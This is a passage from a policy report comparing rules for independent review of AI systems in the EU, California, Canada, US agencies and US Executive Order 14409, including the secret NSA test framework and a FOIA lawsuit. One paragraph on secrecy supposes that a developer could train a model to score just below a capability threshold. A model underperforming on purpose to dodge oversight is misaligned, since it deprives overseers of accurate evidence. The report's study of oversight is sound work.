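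Counting provisions gives longer documents more weight, regardless of their legal force. Documents from New South Wales supply 13 of the 136 provisions, while the EU's binding duty to test the most powerful models supplies one. The figures therefore reflect rule-makers' preferences, not how many systems outsiders review. Only six of the provisions are in binding law, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. The study excludes the US, China, defence, and rules with no specific connection to general-purpose AI.

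Rules that require independent review mostly require it at certification rather than during development, and an existing regulator usually provides it. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, central bank guidance calls for licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Dubai's financial free zone has a certification scheme that relies on its data protection commissioner's existing powers. Draft laws in Nigeria and Kenya would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, as regulators already do in finance.

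Relying on existing regulators to require outside review is quick, because a bank supervisor, for example, already has inspectors and can punish banks that disobey. But their rules cover only the firms they already supervise. A bank in Abu Dhabi that bought the invoice agent would need an outside review of its supplier, while a paper wholesaler in the same city could buy the same agent without one.

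Some governments do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it can't make a company change a model. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act on what it finds. Japan gets some of the same effect through purchasing, because a company that sells generative AI to the government has to pass a verification step before release and another after a major model update.

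Legal force can also be a poor guide to what companies do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers coded what documents require and did not observe whether companies complied, so they may have underestimated Japan's rules and overestimated others.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found a similar pattern in a different sample. Most of the 24 countries they assessed were better prepared in institutions than in evaluation, verification and compliance. Both studies relied on public documents, so neither covers what happens in private.

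### The EU AI Act's two routes

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by use, and for general-purpose models. Article 43 determines who must check a high-risk system before its provider can sell it or put it into service.

For most high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control. A provider of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can choose internal control only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. AI built into products such as medical devices follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

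Two equally dangerous face recognition systems could get different reviewers because only one provider followed the standards. This has some logic, since a standard turns vague duties into specific ones that a provider can check, but US defence contractors' self-assessments were unreliable even with a fixed list of requirements.

Under either route, the provider must complete the assessment before the system goes on the market. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that it planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exception works much like the FDA's change control plans.

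The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. The checks now become compulsory in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU provisions that Schwab and colleagues count as binding include one under which the AI Office itself assesses systems built on general-purpose models before they reach the market. The AI Office is a more independent reviewer than a notified body, which the provider chooses and pays.

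Article 43 doesn't apply to the invoice agent because paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. The list covers mainly threats to people's rights and safety, so it leaves owners to manage the risk that an agent empties their bank account.

### Outside evaluators in the EU code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it doesn't require an outside reviewer. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

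The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not find one. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

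The second exception is realistic, given how few organisations can do this work. But the developer initially decides whether either exception applies, and it also picks the evaluator. In Gujarat, a system that let the plants pick their auditors produced false reports.

Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Schwab and colleagues note that a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but that following it, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. A signatory has to finish its own risk assessment before release and report it to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to wait for the office's approval.

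### Disclosure in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

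A developer could apparently meet this last duty by reporting truthfully that no outsider took part. The law relies on embarrassment to encourage outside review, and that pressure may be weak unless the company's competitors name their evaluators.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. By the deterrence formula used earlier for false declarations, that fine alone can't deter a false statement worth more than $1 million to the company, even if the state catches every one. Delaying a frontier model by a week could easily cost the company more than that.

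California's rules cover catastrophic risk from internal use, which a release review misses. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of this risk. The Hugging Face break-in shows why covering internal use matters, although developers still do these assessments themselves.

### Canada's peer reviews

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. It has been in force since 2019 and was revised in 2025. Departments fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

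Level I systems need no peer review. At Levels II and III, the department must consult at least one qualified expert, and at Level IV at least two. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. The expert can come from a university, a non-profit organisation, a contractor or another part of government, so a reviewer from outside the project may still work for the same employer.

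Publication is the best feature of this arrangement. A department can still ignore the expert's advice, but if the summary is fair, outsiders can see that it did. The department writes or commissions that summary, so the full review is much better evidence.

The level depends partly on the department's own account of its safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the system's impact score by 15%. This lowers a score of 28%, which is Level II, to about 24%, which is Level I, so the system no longer needs peer review. New South Wales removed this weakness when it began rating systems before mitigation.

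### High-impact AI in US agencies

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the AI rules for most federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The strictest apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone within the agency who was not directly involved in developing the system must review that assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

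Of all these rules, the memorandum comes closest to requiring a review that ends in a named person's decision. But the reviewer is not very independent and would score only 1 out of 3 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including the review, for a particular system by determining in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. These conditions are reasonable, but the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency and so has a motive to find them met. Small, time-limited pilots can also skip the minimum practices, so a test like Microsoft's of GPT-4 in India could go ahead without the review.

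Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. The public evidence on whether they did comes mainly from their own yearly inventories and waiver summaries, so it is largely another self-assessment. Even if an inventory entry reports a completed independent review, readers can't tell how long the reviewer spent on it. It would help if OMB picked a few systems at random each year and published the reviewers' comments.

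An agent like the invoice agent would probably count as high-impact if a federal benefits office used it to stop people's payments, but probably not if the office used it only to pay for printer paper.

### Executive Order 14409

None of these US rules puts the federal government in the position of reviewing a developer's model before release. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does so, for developers that volunteer. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the following process:

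1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
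4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order gives nobody the power to stop a release. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could take part and offer only a week.

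The final executive order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Taft also explains that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. Thirty days is enough to find serious flaws, since UK government testers got around GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of work, but it is short compared with the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic.

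The access period comes before release to partners, so a model that a developer keeps for its own staff may never go through it. The tests also measure what a model can do in an attack, but not whether an agent built on the model can resist prompt injection, which matters more to most companies that rent one.

### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said they had met the deadline. But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

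Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. It supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the administration created the process without legislation and that nobody outside the executive branch oversees it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

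The government first released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages showed little beyond the names of two officials in the discussion. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four items: the framework itself, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements.

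On 30 October the government refused to release any of its AI framework records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. Nearly all of the other 28 are emails to AI laboratories that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

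Those messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners five weeks before the framework's date. It has evidently used the process since. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. If the tests are badly designed, nobody outside has the access and expertise to notice.

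The order gives the NSA a slightly smaller role than this. It has the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security develop the tests with the NSA, and it requires the director to consult several officials before deciding. But all of them work for the same administration, and the NSA has the most relevant expertise, so the objection mostly holds.

The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it may want to use the products it assesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

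The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money. But several work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose standard they would be checking. They would probably still catch technical errors, because checking a test's design depends more on expertise than on independence. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or a bank could find out whether it qualifies.

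### Secrecy and voluntary terms

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which attacks the US finds hardest to stop. A public list of trusted partners would show criminals which companies have early access to a powerful hacking tool. The government also says that it derived the list from developers' confidential customer lists, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security.

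These arguments are much weaker for the rules of the process. A developer can't game a test by knowing how long it lasts, who decides, or whether appeals are allowed. A seven-page framework is also unlikely to contain much of the test itself. The government says it can't separate any part for release. Outsiders can't judge that claim without seeing the document, but the legal authority for the programme probably isn't a technical secret.

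Secrecy also affects competition, because a small company with a model near the threshold can't plan for a review process without seeing the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large companies have read the rules, that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

The best argument for voluntary terms is speed. Congress had not passed a law requiring such tests, but the order had agencies produce a framework in 60 days. Developers that take part willingly may also share more than a compulsory scheme could force them to. The Pentagon's programme for defence contractors shows the risk of making outside assessment compulsory before there are enough assessors.

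Developers can decline a voluntary review, and those that most need one are probably the most likely to decline, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to avoid it. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or the review is too short.

Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The order's text doesn't support that, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. After that, a developer may think it unwise to refuse an invitation. If so, the scheme has some of the force of a licensing system without published criteria or a right of appeal.

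The arrangement may change soon. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day deadline and told laboratories to report incidents. The task force's head may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could pool scarce expertise, but the companies under review would write the standards.

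### The instruments compared

The table shows the rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who reviews | How independent | Must deployment wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 43, most listed high-risk uses | The provider | Not independent | Yes, for the provider's own assessment (from December 2027) |
| EU AI Act, Article 43, biometric systems that don't fully apply official standards | A notified body | A separate organisation with official approval, which the provider normally chooses and pays | Yes, for the notified body's certificate (from December 2027) |
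| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | Separate organisations that the developer chooses | Yes, for the developer's own risk assessment, but not for official approval |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | The developer, which discloses any outside involvement | No independence required | Only until the developer publishes its report |
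| Canada's directive, Levels II to IV | At least one expert, or two at Level IV | Outside the project, but possibly in the same government | Yes, until the department publishes the review or a summary |
| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | Someone in the agency who was not directly involved in development | Same management | Yes, unless the agency waives the review or runs a pilot |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer volunteers | Outside the developer, but the NSA helps set the standard that it applies | No, though a developer can agree to give access for up to 30 days first |
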